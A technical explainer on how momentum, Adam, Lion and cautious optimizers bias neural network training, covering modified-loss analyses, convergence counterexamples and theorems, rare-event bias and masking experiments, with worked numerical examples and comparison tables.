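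The second-moment estimate causes a longer delay of a different kind. Suppose a slope falls to a hundredth of its old value without changing sign. √v still reflects the old slope, so Adam's steps become much shorter than η. Recovering to 0.7η takes about 180 steps with β₂ = 0.95, and about 9,200 with β₂ = 0.999. The parameter keeps moving downhill throughout, so the delay only rescales its steps. But after a period of large gradients, Adam can take thousands of steps to regain its ability to remove slightly harmful components quickly.

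### Momentum as gradient descent on another loss

When the gradient changes slowly, we can describe momentum without referring to past steps. Cattaneo and Shigida do this by writing every earlier position in terms of the current one.

Late in a run with a steady gradient, each heavy-ball step moves the parameters by about −ηg/(1 − β). The position k steps ago was therefore roughly

θ + kηg/(1 − β)

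Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how each slope changes as each parameter moves. The gradient at the old position was about

g + kηHg/(1 − β)

The weights βᵏ on these old gradients sum to 1/(1 − β), and the sum of kβᵏ is β/(1 − β)². This gives

m ≈ (1/(1 − β)) × [g + (ηβ/(1 − β)²) Hg]

Since Hg is half the gradient of |g|², the bracket is the gradient of

L̃ = L + (ηβ/(2(1 − β)²)) |g|²

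To this accuracy, heavy-ball momentum is plain gradient descent on L̃ with a learning rate of η/(1 − β). The extra term, which is 45η|g|² when β = 0.9, penalises steep places. Cattaneo and Shigida interpret this penalty as a pull towards flatter regions, where networks may generalise better, though they note that the evidence linking flatness to generalisation is mixed.

The bracket also has the form of a preconditioned gradient, with the preconditioner I + (ηβ/(1 − β)²)H, where I is the identity matrix. This matrix mixes parameters, so it can send one of them uphill, as in the earlier two-parameter example. If H has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), the learning rate is 0.001 and the slopes are 1 and −0.05, then the preconditioned slopes are about 1.086 and 0.027. The second slope changes sign, so the second parameter goes uphill.

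The cause is the same delay as before. The first parameter's fall has steadily lowered the second parameter's slope, which was positive a few steps earlier, and the average still reflects that earlier value. For heavy-ball momentum at small learning rates, the delayed response and the changed objective therefore describe the same movement, so the penalty can't be an additional cause of uphill steps.

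### When the modified loss is accurate

The derivation assumes that the gradient changes little over the recent steps that momentum averages. Cattaneo and Shigida prove that over a fixed amount of training, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate η, the approximation stays within a constant times η² of the true path. In their proof this constant grows exponentially with the amount of training, so the bound is weak for long runs.

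The overshooting example is far outside the range where the formula works. In that example, L̃ is ten times L and the effective learning rate is 1, so the formula predicts a first step from 1 to −9 and then rapid divergence. But the actual parameter oscillates and settles at zero.

Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) prove in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* that full-batch heavy-ball momentum is exactly plain gradient descent on a modified loss, if the original loss is smooth enough and the learning rate is small enough. The momentum must also start at a particular value that depends on the starting position. A run that starts with a different momentum approaches this behaviour exponentially fast.

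They also prove that the modified loss has zero gradient at exactly the same points as L. At each of these points, the two losses have the same number of upward-curving directions and the same number of downward-curving ones, so every ordinary minimum of one is a minimum of the other. Momentum in this regime can change the path the network takes and which minimum it reaches, but it can't make a component settle where L has a nonzero slope.

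The exact modified loss has no simple formula, but the paper provides corrections of any order. For L = ½θ² with β = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.002, they improve the predicted rate as follows:

| Description | Long-run reduction in θ per step |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent on L at rate η/(1 − β) | 2.00% |
| With the penalty on \|g\|² | 2.36% |
| With the next correction | 2.50% |
| Actual heavy-ball momentum | 2.65% |

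The same paper covers minibatches. If training starts with zero momentum and the learning rate times the curvature is at most (1 − √β)², each step is exactly a gradient step on some loss. That loss changes from step to step, but at any given step it is one function of all the parameters. When averaged over random orders of the data, the first correction penalizes the variance of the minibatch gradients as well as |g|². For β = 0.9, the coefficient on the variance is about 2.4η. This is smaller than the 45η on |g|², but the variance can be far larger than |g|².

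The limit (1 − √β)² is about 0.0026 for β = 0.9, which is also where the single parameter starts to overshoot. Above this limit, the current position no longer determines the next move. A parameter that passes through zero with momentum keeps moving, while one that started at zero stays there, so no rule based only on position and step number can describe both. Cattaneo and Shigida note that the product of learning rate and curvature need not be small in the middle of training. The modified loss therefore works well for directions in which the loss curves gently, but for the most sharply curved directions we have to use the energy instead.

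### The corrections for Adam and Lion

Adam has two memories, and their effects oppose each other. The average age of the gradients in m is β₁/(1 − β₁), which is 9 steps for β₁ = 0.9. The average age in v is β₂/(1 − β₂), which is 19 steps for β₂ = 0.95 and 999 for β₂ = 0.999. If a slope has been shrinking, both m and √v are too large for the current position, but √v is further out of date. The ratio m/√v is therefore too small, so Adam takes a shorter step than it would without memory. If the slope has been growing, the step is longer.

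In their earlier paper, Cattaneo and Shigida turn this into a modified loss for AdamW. Apart from a term due to weight decay, and with ε close to zero, it is

L̃ = L + η (β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)) × (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

The coefficient is −10η with decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95, and −990η with 0.9 and 0.999. Adam's memory therefore biases training toward larger slopes, the opposite of heavy-ball momentum's effect.

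Adam's step on this modified loss divides each slope of L̃ by |gᵢ|, the size of the same parameter's slope under L, so it differs from the plain gradient of L̃. For a loss with second-derivative rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), in a region where both slopes are positive, the corrections to the first and second parameters' steps are proportional to 1/g₁ and 1/g₂. The first correction changes with θ₂ in proportion to −0.5/g₁², and the second changes with θ₁ in proportion to −0.5/g₂². These rates differ unless the slopes are equal, so the correction fails the symmetry test and isn't the gradient of any function. But it is a positive rescaling of one function's gradient, so this version of Adam combines a changed objective, shared by all parameters, with rescaling.

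When ε is not negligible, the weight on the correction depends on the parameter's own slope. With decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95, the weight goes from −10 for slopes well above ε to +9 for slopes well below it, where Adam behaves like ordinary momentum. The memory therefore favours steepness through some parameters and penalises it through others, and no single modified loss of this form describes both effects. With the default ε, the change happens at slopes of about 10⁻⁸, which occur in some layers of large models.

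This is the closest these analyses come to an objective that differs between parameters. But without weight decay, the correction is zero wherever the gradient of L is zero, so it doesn't give any parameter a separate place to settle. The correction is also a small-step approximation that breaks down when a slope is about to change sign, which is when Adam's delayed response moves a parameter uphill.

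Lion, an optimizer found by automated search, moves each parameter against the sign of a weighted sum of its momentum and its current gradient. A slightly outdated gradient usually has the same sign as the current one, so including past gradients usually doesn't change the step. Cattaneo and Shigida analyse Lion with a smoothed version of the sign function and find that the correction vanishes as this function gets sharper, except where a slope is near zero. They suggest that this may partly explain reports that Lion generalises better than AdamW on some tasks.

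In minibatch training, Adam's √v measures the noise as well as the slope. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) splits the average correction into the full-batch term and five noise terms, and predicts that the best decay rates depend on the batch size. The coefficients of −10η and −990η therefore don't directly describe language model training.

### Adding up one component's contributions

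Momentum accumulates past slopes of the shared loss, and the penalties are functions of those same slopes, so a component receives no signal from anywhere else. An update rule could still use this shared signal in a way that lets one component keep moving uphill and gain independently. For heavy-ball momentum with exact gradients, a calculation for one parameter at a time rules this out.

Let dₖ be the parameter's move at step k and gₖ its slope just after that move. The update rule says that dₖ₊₁ + ηgₖ = βdₖ. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the parameter's first-order contribution to the loss at the next step:

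gₖdₖ₊₁ = (β²dₖ² − dₖ₊₁² − η²gₖ²)/(2η)

Only the first term on the right is positive. Over a run that started without momentum, each β²dₖ² is smaller in magnitude than the −dₖ² from the previous step, so the total is never positive. In the overshooting example, the first six contributions are −0.100, −0.162, −0.168, −0.126, −0.058 and +0.007, which add up to about −0.608.

This holds for any loss and any learning rate, and since it holds for every parameter, it also holds for every component. If we start counting in the middle of a run, the total can be positive, but by no more than β²d²/(2η), where d is the parameter's last move before the count begins. A component can therefore go uphill only on momentum from its own earlier moves.

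The same algebra works for Adam without weight decay if β₂ is at least β₁⁴, which is 0.656 for β₁ = 0.9. In one step, v can't fall below β₂ times its previous value, so the stored term can't grow faster than the forgetting in m reduces it. The learning rate also must not rise by more than about 20 percent from one step to the next, and warmup from near zero can break this condition in the first few steps of a run. For Muon with plain momentum and exact orthogonal updates, the total is never positive for a whole weight matrix, but the argument doesn't extend to single rows or neurons.

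A zero or negative total doesn't prove that a component is useful. The total leaves out second-order effects, through which several components can overshoot together. It also describes the path taken during training rather than the effect of removing the component at the end.

Minibatches leave a larger gap in this argument, since the calculation uses the gradients that the optimizer received, which in practice are noisy estimates. The same total computed with the true gradients can be positive, because momentum carries old noise forward and Adam divides each gradient by a quantity that depends on that gradient's noise. Adam's division can introduce a lasting bias because rare large gradients count for less than frequent small ones.

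## Convergence theorems: when Adam settles away from the minimum

With exact gradients and no weight decay, Adam settles only where the gradient of the shared loss is zero. With minibatches, it can settle where the gradient is not zero and stay there however long training continues. This happens because Adam divides each minibatch gradient by a quantity computed partly from that same gradient. Sampling noise alone doesn't cause it, since plain minibatch gradient descent with a suitably shrinking learning rate still converges to the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss.

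### A divisor that contains the current gradient

Set β₁ to zero, so that there is no momentum, and suppose ε is negligible. Take one parameter and hold the network fixed. Let g be the slope that a random minibatch gives for this parameter. The average of g over all minibatches is the true slope. If v₋ is the second-moment estimate just before the minibatch arrives, Adam's step is

Δθ = −η g / √(β₂v₋ + (1 − β₂)g²)

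Suppose first that the divisor were √v₋. Only earlier minibatches affect v₋, so it is independent of g, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages:

average step = −η × (average of 1/√v₋) × (true slope)

Because the middle factor is positive, the average step would go downhill and be zero exactly where the true gradient is zero, so the division would only rescale the gradient.

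The real divisor also contains g², so the average no longer splits into two factors. Instead it takes the form

average step = −η × average of w(g)g

where w(g) is the average of 1/√(β₂v₋ + (1 − β₂)g²) over the possible values of v₋. This weight is always positive, but it shrinks as g gets larger in either direction. The parameter settles where the weighted average of the minibatch gradients is zero, which is usually not where the plain average is zero.

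If each minibatch contains a single example, w is a weight on training examples. The weight depends on the slope the example gives for this parameter. The same example may give a large slope for one parameter and a small slope for another, so its weight differs between them. The table shows how strongly the weight depends on β₂, with v₋ held constant and the weight set to 1 for a gradient of size √v₋.

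| Size of gradient relative to √v₋ | Weight, β₂ = 0 | Weight, β₂ = 0.95 | Weight, β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

All but extreme gradients get nearly equal weight when β₂ = 0.999, but when β₂ = 0.95, a gradient ten times the usual size gets less than half the usual weight.

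### A parameter that settles at the median

The effect is strongest when β₂ is also zero, which turns Adam into sign descent. Suppose a parameter θ has to predict a number x that is 0 in 90 percent of examples and 10 in the rest. The loss on one example is ½(θ − x)², with slope θ − x. The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 1, where it is

½ × (0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9²) = 4.5

At this point, nine examples in ten give a slope of 1 and the tenth gives a slope of −9, so the slopes average to zero. Sign descent with a batch size of one uses only the signs. It moves θ down by η nine times and up by η once, so its average step is −0.8η, and this is the same at every θ between 0 and 10. Below zero, both kinds of example move θ up, so θ settles at 0, the median of the data, apart from jitter of about one learning rate. The average loss there is 5.0.

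The shared loss still has a slope of −1 at θ = 0, so a small increase in θ would lower it. If θ starts at the mean and η is 0.001, θ reaches 0 in about 1,250 steps. The shared loss, which averages over all examples, rises on average throughout, even though each small step lowers the loss on the example that produced it. The rise can't be a delayed response, because the update rule has no memory. Plain gradient descent on the same examples would instead hover around 1.

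If the network also has a second parameter φ, which predicts a number y that is equally likely to be 4, 5 or 6, the shared loss is the sum of the two squared-error terms. When φ is 5, as many examples push it up as down, so it settles there. Because 5 is both the median and the mean of y, φ ends up where equal weights on all examples would put it, while θ ends up where it would if a tenth of the examples were ignored.

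With more parameters, there may be no single weighting of the examples that explains where all the parameters settle. Suppose three parameters have to predict three numbers, and the data contain (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10) equally often. Under any weighting of the examples, the best predictions are weighted averages of these three points, so they add up to 10. But each parameter has a target of 0 two-thirds of the time, so sign descent takes all three to 0, as if each had been trained without the one kind of example where its target is 10. The loss is then 50, compared with 33.3 at the mean.

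Whether these parameters have different objectives depends on what counts as an objective. In this example, sign descent follows the slope of the sum of the absolute errors, which is a single function of all three parameters. Such a function exists because no parameter affects another's slope. In a real network, parameters do affect each other's slopes, so there may be no such function. Even in this example, no reweighting of the training examples would move the minimum of the shared loss to the point where sign descent settles.

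### Reddi's counterexample

Sashank Reddi and colleagues showed in 2018 that this bias can move a parameter in the wrong direction. Their example has one parameter x, limited to the range from −1 to 1, and a repeating cycle of n minibatches. The first minibatch gives a slope of n, and each of the other n − 1 gives a slope of −1. The slopes add up to 1, so x should decrease to −1. Adam with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(n² + 1) takes x to +1 instead, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) restate the result in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*.

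For n = 3, this formula gives β₂ = 0.1. Once the cycle has repeated for a while, v is about 8.21 after the slope of 3, then 1.72 and 1.07 after the two slopes of −1. The three steps, in learning rates, are

−3/√8.21 + 1/√1.72 + 1/√1.07 ≈ −1.05 + 0.76 + 0.97 = +0.68

The large gradient is three times the size of each small one, but its step is barely larger. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *AdaShift*, derive a general formula for v in such cycles, which gives the following net movements without momentum:

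| Length of cycle (n) | β₂ | Net movement per cycle, in learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | +0.68 (wrong direction) |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.48 |
| 100 | 0.95 | +15.0 (wrong direction) |
| 100 | 0.999 | +0.15 (wrong direction) |
| 100 | 0.9999 | −0.07 |

Raising β₂ corrects the direction for any given n, but a larger n brings the problem back. In this example, 1 − β₂ has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n² as n grows. Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ below √β₂, which includes the settings developers use, some n makes Adam fail. Adam can still fail when the minibatches come in random order, or when the learning rate shrinks inversely with the square root of the step number.

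Reddi and colleagues traced the problem to drops in v, which let Adam's effective learning rate grow again after a large gradient. Their modified optimizer, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v so far. Zhou and colleagues object that one very large gradient then slows training permanently.

### AdaShift and the correlation

Zhou and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the correlation between v and the current gradient. They define a gradient's net update factor as its total contribution to the parameter's movement, including later contributions through momentum, divided by the gradient itself. Under plain momentum with a constant learning rate, the factor is the same for every gradient, so momentum doesn't change their relative weighting. Under Adam in Reddi's cycle, the large gradient has the smallest factor. Momentum doesn't remove the correlation, because while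 a gradient is still acting through m, its square is still in v.

They also prove a converse for β₁ = 0 and a fixed learning rate. If v has a fixed distribution and is independent of the current gradient, then every gradient has the same expected factor. This is the calculation from the start of this section, where the average splits into two factors.

Their optimizer, AdaShift, removes the overlap by computing v only from gradients at least n steps old and averaging only the latest n gradients for the momentum. This assumes that minibatches are independent and that the loss changes little over n steps. Zhou and colleagues report that AdaShift solves the counterexample and trains networks about as well as Adam. They also prove that in a fixed repeating cycle, a large enough β₁ nearly removes the problem for any β₂, because m then approaches the average gradient of the whole cycle. They argue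 that the bias is undesirable even when Adam moves in the right direction, because it slows Adam down.

### The effect of one outlier

A single very large gradient has two effects under Adam, and only one of them changes where a parameter settles. Suppose a parameter's gradients have had size 1 for a long time, so that v is 1, and β₂ is 0.999. Then a gradient of 1,000 arrives, and v becomes

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000² ≈ 1,001

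After the outlier gradient of 1,000, the square root of Adam's running average of squared gradients is about 31.6. Without momentum, the outlier moves the parameter by 1,000/31.6, or about 32 learning rates. Momentum with β₁ = 0.9 spreads almost the same total over a few dozen steps, starting with one of about 3.2 learning rates. A gradient of a million would also move the parameter by only about 32 learning rates, because the limit without momentum is 1/√(1 − β₂). In plain gradient descent, the outlier of 1,000 would move the parameter as far as 1,000 ordinary gradients.

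The outlier also shortens the steps that follow, so ordinary gradients of size 1 at first produce steps of about 1/32 of the learning rate. The excess in v decays by a factor of 0.999 per step, so it takes ln(1,000)/0.001, or about 6,900 steps, to fall to 1, the ordinary level of v. Even then, the steps are only about 0.7 times the learning rate.

If the ordinary gradients all point the same way, they move the parameter by about 1,700 times the learning rate over those 6,900 steps, instead of 6,900 times. The lost movement is therefore about 5,200 times the learning rate, far more than the 32 times that the outlier itself moves the parameter. With β₂ = 0.95, the outlier moves the parameter by only about 4.5 times the learning rate without momentum, and the slowdown fades in about 210 steps.

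This slowdown only rescales later steps, as does the slow recovery after a period of large gradients. The bias comes from the outlier's effect on its own step, which is only 32 times as long as an ordinary step even though its gradient is 1,000 times as large.

### Convergence when the problem comes first

Reddi's theorem is compatible with Adam's success in practice because Reddi fixes β₁ and β₂ first and then constructs a problem on which Adam fails to converge to the minimum. Engineers start with a problem and then tune β₁ and β₂. Zhang and colleagues prove that unmodified Adam converges when the settings are tuned after the problem is fixed.

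Their theorem covers a loss that is an average over n minibatches. It assumes that no minibatch gradient changes faster than in proportion to the movement of the parameters, and that the loss is bounded below. The learning rate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the step number, and β₁ is below √β₂. A further assumption limits the minibatch gradients gⱼ at every point:

|g₁|² + |g₂|² + … + |gₙ|² ≤ D₁ × |full gradient|² + D₀

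D₀ measures how much the minibatch gradients can differ where the full gradient is zero. If β₂ is above a threshold that depends on the problem, the expected gradient at the best point so far shrinks towards a limit proportional to √D₀, except in cases where a different measure of the gradient applies. This limit goes to zero as β₂ approaches one.

If D₀ is zero, every minibatch gradient vanishes wherever the full gradient does, and the gradient at the best point so far goes to zero. D₀ is zero for a network that fits every example perfectly. It can't be zero for a language model, because the same text can continue in different ways. It also isn't zero in the problem of predicting 0 or 10, because the two kinds of example give slopes of 1 and −9 at the minimum. When D₀ isn't zero, the theorem guarantees only that Adam reaches a neighbourhood of a point with zero gradient. Zhang and colleagues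 also show this in an experiment on a simple bowl-shaped loss, where Adam doesn't reach zero gradient even with a shrinking learning rate.

They also prove that for any n of at least 3, if D₁ is at least 2n², there is a loss on which Adam diverges to infinity throughout a region of small β₁ and β₂. This region includes sign descent, and it grows to cover all settings as n goes to infinity. They tested 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on each of two image datasets. Errors were low for almost every β₁ when β₂ was large, and about 1.4 times higher when both were small.

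The threshold for β₂ rises with n, so training with small minibatches requires a larger β₂. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model whose best β₂ was 0.999 at a batch size of 64 and 0.95 at batch sizes of 2,048 and above.

The theorem doesn't show that β₂ = 0.95 is high enough for a large training run. The guarantee requires 1 − β₂ to be smaller than a constant times (1 − β₁ⁿ)/n⁵. If training uses each minibatch once, n is about the number of steps, so n⁵ is about 10³⁰ for a run of a million steps. The paper doesn't claim the fifth power is necessary, so the true threshold could be much less strict.

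### The Adam vector field

To locate the point within this neighbourhood where Adam settles, we need its average movement from each point. Dereich and Jentzen (2024), in *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer*, define this as the Adam vector field. Hold the parameters fixed and feed Adam an endless series of independent minibatches, so that both of its averages forget their starting values. For one parameter, let g₀ be the latest slope, g₁ the one before, and so on. The field is

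F(θ) = −(1 − β₁) × average of (g₀ + β₁g₁ + β₁²g₂ + …) / (ε + √((1 − β₂)(g₀² + β₂g₁² + β₂²g₂² + …)))

The numerator alone would average to the true slope, since its weights sum to 1/(1 − β₁). The denominator contains the same slopes, so F can differ from zero where the true slope is zero.

Dereich and Jentzen prove that Adam stays close to the path dθ/dt = F(θ) if the learning rate shrinks slowly enough and nearby paths of the field F draw together. The typical distance from the path is proportional to the square root of the learning rate. If the path leads to a point where F is zero, Adam settles at that point. A later result, which Dereich and colleagues describe as very general, shows that if Adam converges, it converges to a zero of F.

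When β₂ is close to one, v fluctuates little and F has a simple approximation. Dereich and Jentzen expand it in powers of 1 − β₂. If ε is negligible, their first two terms cancel where

true slope ≈ ½(1 − β₂) × (1 − β₁)/(1 − β₁β₂) × (average of g³)/(average of g²)

The cube shows the direction of the bias. It is large and negative if a few large negative gradients oppose many small positive ones, as in the 0/10 example. The average of g³ there is −72 at the mean, and the average of g² is 9. Without momentum and with a batch size of one, the formula puts the resting point at

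θ ≈ 1 − 4(1 − β₂)

This gives 0.996 for β₂ = 0.999 and 0.8 for β₂ = 0.95. The loss at 0.8 is 4.52, so even with a batch size of one, most of the excess loss from sign descent is gone. Momentum with β₁ = 0.9 reduces the shift further, to about 0.14 for β₂ = 0.95.

### The symmetry theorem

The approximation suggests that Adam settles at the minimum when positive and negative gradients balance in size as well as on average. The Adam symmetry theorem of Dereich and colleagues makes this exact for a simple class of problems, in which the loss is the squared distance between the parameters and a data point, and each data point independently takes one of two values. The theorem assumes that ε is positive, that β₁² is below β₂, and that the learning rate shrinks to zero but not too fast, for example in proportion to n^(−r) for any r between 0 and 1.

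Under these assumptions, Adam converges to the minimum for every batch size if and only if the data are symmetric about their mean. Data with two distinct values are symmetric only when each value has probability one half. The 0/10 data are not symmetric, so Adam doesn't converge to the mean for at least one batch size. More training or a smaller final learning rate wouldn't fix this, although both help plain gradient descent.

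Dereich and colleagues prove that with this squared-error loss, Adam converges to the mean for any bounded, symmetric data and any batch size. At the mean, gradients of +a and −a are equally likely and equally weighted, so they cancel. The proof treats each parameter separately because each parameter's field depends only on that parameter's data. The result can therefore be applied to φ on its own, and it shows that φ settles at 5 even if θ settles away from its minimum.

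The bias in the theorem comes from noise, so it disappears when there is none. If every data point is the same, the data are trivially symmetric and Adam converges to the minimum. Adam also converges to the minimum in full-batch training.

### How large the bias may be

A second theorem by Dereich and colleagues covers strongly convex losses, which curve upward at least as steeply as some fixed bowl. It assumes bounded data and that Adam's parameters stay bounded. For large enough minibatches of M examples, the typical distance from the minimum is at most

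C₁ × (1 − β₂)/M + C₂ × √(current learning rate)

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the problem, and C₂ also depends on the decay rates. Plain minibatch gradient descent has only the second term. The first term is the bias, and it stays when the learning rate goes to zero.

The approximation with g³ explains why the bias falls in proportion to 1/M. If the true slope is close to zero, averaging over M independent examples divides the average of g² by M and the average of g³ by M², so their ratio falls by a factor of M. In the 0/10 example with β₂ = 0.95 and no momentum, a batch size of 32 moves the resting point from 0.8 to about 0.994.

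Dereich and colleagues use the same bound to roughly compare the bias with ordinary noise. With M = 32 and β₂ = 0.95, the factor (1 − β₂)/M is 1/640, which exceeds the square root of the learning rate only if that rate is below about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. They give 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ as the usual range of learning rates, so the bias would dominate only near the bottom of it. The comparison leaves out C₁ and C₂, which could change the result considerably in either direction.

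Language models are trained with far larger minibatches. A minibatch of 25 million tokens contains roughly 3,000 sequences of about 8,000 tokens each. If we count each sequence as an independent example, the bias exceeds the noise only at learning rates below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, again ignoring the constants. No published learning rate in the paper's list of language models is close to that, so for a typical parameter the bias is probably much smaller than the noise.

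But an average over parameters can hide larger effects on rare events. If we divide the numbers in the 0/10 example by ten, θ becomes the predicted probability of an event that happens in a tenth of the examples. Adam with β₂ = 0.95 and a batch size of one then settles at 0.08 instead of 0.1. The same calculation applies to a parameter that controls the log-odds of an event under the usual loss for language models, because the slope of that loss with respect to the parameter is also the predicted probability minus the outcome.

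Under the formula without momentum, the predicted probability of a rare event with true probability p is too low by a fraction of about 1/(2N), where N = pM/(1 − β₂) is the expected number of occurrences within the memory of the second-moment estimate. With β₂ = 0.95 and minibatches of 25 million tokens, this memory spans about 500 million tokens. An event that occurs once in ten million tokens would occur about 50 times in that span, so its predicted probability would be about 1 percent too low. Adding momentum with β₁ = 0.9 reduces the error to about 0.7 percent. These estimates assume that occurrences are independent and that a single parameter controls the prediction. If the occurrences cluster in a few documents, N is effectively smaller and the bias is larger.

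The approximation fails if N is below about one, and the bias can then be severe. In Reddi's example with n = 100 and β₂ = 0.95, the large gradient comes once every 100 steps while the memory lasts about 20 steps, and the parameter moves steadily in the wrong direction. A large minibatch therefore protects a parameter only from examples that appear regularly. The parameters most at risk receive large gradients from very rare examples and small opposing gradients from most other examples.

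These estimates don't give the size of the bias in an actual network. Network losses are almost never convex, so the error bound doesn't apply to them directly, and training may end long before the parameters reach a resting point. Other parameters may also compensate for one that has settled in the wrong place. The g³ formula can still be used to measure the bias, using only the averages of g, g² and g³ for each parameter over many minibatches at a fixed point in training. The bias depends on how a parameter's gradients are distributed, so it could benefit a component only through that distribution.

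## Experiments that remove or alter part of the update

Several groups have changed part of the update and trained the network again to test whether uphill moves are simply wasted or carry useful information from earlier minibatches. Cancelling these moves should speed up training in the first case and harm it in the second.

### Cancelling moves that disagree with the latest gradient

Let u be the update that an optimizer proposes, so that the ordinary step is θ ← θ − ηu. For Adam, u is m̂/(√v̂ + ε). The cautious optimizers of Liang and colleagues check the sign of u against the latest minibatch gradient g for each parameter:

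θ ← θ − η × (d/(k + 1)) × u if u and g have the same sign

θ stays where it is otherwise

Here d is the number of parameters in a weight matrix and k is the number whose steps are kept. The factor d/(k + 1) compensates for the cancelled steps. The optimizer still updates the averages m and v with every parameter's gradient, even when that parameter's step is cancelled.

With exact gradients, the cautious rule limits overshooting. In the earlier example, a parameter under heavy-ball momentum overshot its minimum at 0 and reached −0.604. Without the enlargement factor, the cautious rule would hold it at −0.029 for 21 steps while the old momentum decayed, and then let it turn back.

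In language model training, where g comes from a minibatch, the rule cancels the moves of about 45 percent of parameters, according to a conference poster by Liang and colleagues. The remaining moves therefore grow by a factor of about 1.8. In the published AdamW version, weight decay grows by the same factor, so this version differs from ordinary AdamW in more than the removal of uphill moves.

Minibatch noise alone can produce a figure of 45 percent, so the figure doesn't mean that momentum pushes almost half of the network uphill on the shared loss. Suppose a parameter's true slope is zero, so that moving it doesn't change the shared loss to first order, and its minibatch gradients are independent, normally distributed noise. The momentum and the latest gradient then have opposite signs on about 36 percent of steps with β₁ = 0.9, and on 45 percent with β₁ = 0.99. The share would also be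 higher if gradients tended to reverse from one step to the next, as they do when a parameter oscillates.

Now suppose the true slope is a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise. The latest gradient has the wrong sign on 46 percent of steps, but the momentum, which averages many gradients, has the wrong sign on only 33 percent. They disagree on 36 percent of steps, and the momentum is right in about two thirds of those cases, so the cautious rule would cancel downhill moves about twice as often as uphill ones. The moves it keeps are right 66 percent of the time, which is no better than without the rule.

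### Results for cautious optimizers

Liang and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter language model on 50 billion tokens of web text, using minibatches of up to 2 million tokens. They report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. At the best learning rate for each, cautious AdamW reached 18.68 and AdamW reached 18.97. Lion improved more, from 21.40 to 19.80, and cautious Lion trained stably at a learning rate where ordinary Lion diverged. On a small image classification task, cautious AdamW raised accuracy from 72.1 to 73.5 percent.

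They then tuned both versions of AdamW more thoroughly on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and the gains shrank to between 0.1 and 1.0 percent. For comparison, Orvieto and Gower trained a 160-million-parameter model with Adam from three random starting points and report an interval of about 1 percent either side of the average perplexity. The 1.2-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the cautious rule on five of seven benchmarks, but each improvement was smaller than one standard error.

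Joo, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran their own comparison of Adam and cautious Adam in *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* and found larger gains at three sizes and a small loss at the fourth.

| Experiment | Parameters | Adam or AdamW | Cautious version | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 130M | 27.39 | 27.30 | −0.3% |
| | 300M | 18.30 | 18.28 | −0.1% |
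| | 520M | 15.07 | 14.92 | −1.0% |
| | 1.2B | 11.36 | 11.32 | −0.3% |
| Joo and colleagues | 60M | 30.79 | 29.70 | −3.5% |
| | 130M | 24.77 | 23.59 | −4.8% |
| | 350M | 18.42 | 18.58 | +0.9% |
| | 1B | 16.35 | 15.92 | −2.6% |

The larger gains may partly reflect a weak baseline. In Joo and colleagues' experiments, Adam did worse than RMSprop, which is roughly Adam without momentum, at all three sizes with results for both. Orvieto and Gower tuned far more and found a large advantage for Adam.

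Weak baselines are common in this field. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers, including cautious AdamW, on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and up to eight times the usual amount of data for their size. They list a claimed twofold speed-up for cautious AdamW, but found that adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied training recipe, which they say Liang and colleagues used, could double the speed of ordinary AdamW on a 100-million-parameter model. After they tuned every method, the optimizers that treat each parameter separately were on average less than 1.2 times as fast as AdamW. They warn against comparing runs before training ends, because the ranking can change as the learning rate falls.

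### A control that drops moves at random

The cautious rule makes updates sparser, which might help regardless of which moves it drops. Joo and colleagues provide a control for this. At every step, they either skip or double the update to each part of the network, choosing independently and with equal probability. They still use every gradient in the second-moment estimate.

One experiment randomly dropped updates from RMSprop while training a model with 130 million parameters. Perplexity fell from 22.64 to 21.81 when one coin toss decided whether to drop the update for a whole block of parameters, and to 21.73 when each parameter had its own toss. RMSprop always moves a parameter against the sign of its latest minibatch gradient, so the cautious rule would have had no disagreement between the update and that gradient to remove. Dropping updates can evidently improve training without removing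 any such disagreement.

Joo and colleagues explain the benefit through curvature. The coin tosses leave the average update Δ unchanged but make it noisier, which adds about ½ΔᵀHΔ to the expected loss, where H here contains only the curvature within each block. This extra loss is large when the update points along a steeply curved direction, so they argue that it steers training towards flatter regions. The formula applies to a single step, and the effect on the whole path is an interpretation.

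Their optimizer Magma combines random skipping with a measure of agreement, shrinking a block's update when its momentum and latest gradient point in different directions. With RMSprop at 130 million parameters, Magma reached 21.66, so random skipping alone accounts for about 85 percent of the gain. At this size, agreement with the latest gradient seems to matter much less than the skipping.

These tests all compare the loss of whole networks, and the masks act on most or all of each network. A small component could gain from the moves that the cautious rule cancels and still change the total loss by far less than the differences in the table. Researchers could detect this by applying the rule to a single component and tracking that component's size and effect on the loss.

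### How cancelling moves can send a parameter the wrong way

In *MGUP*, Chang and Yuan (2026) argue that the cautious rule can prevent training from converging. Their counterexample has one parameter x and n minibatches. While x is above −1, the slopes match Reddi's example, with n for one minibatch and −1 for each of the others, so x should decrease. Below −1, the losses bend so that the minimum is at −2. In their slides, cautious Adam diverges on this problem, while a version that shrinks disagreeing moves instead of cancelling them converges.

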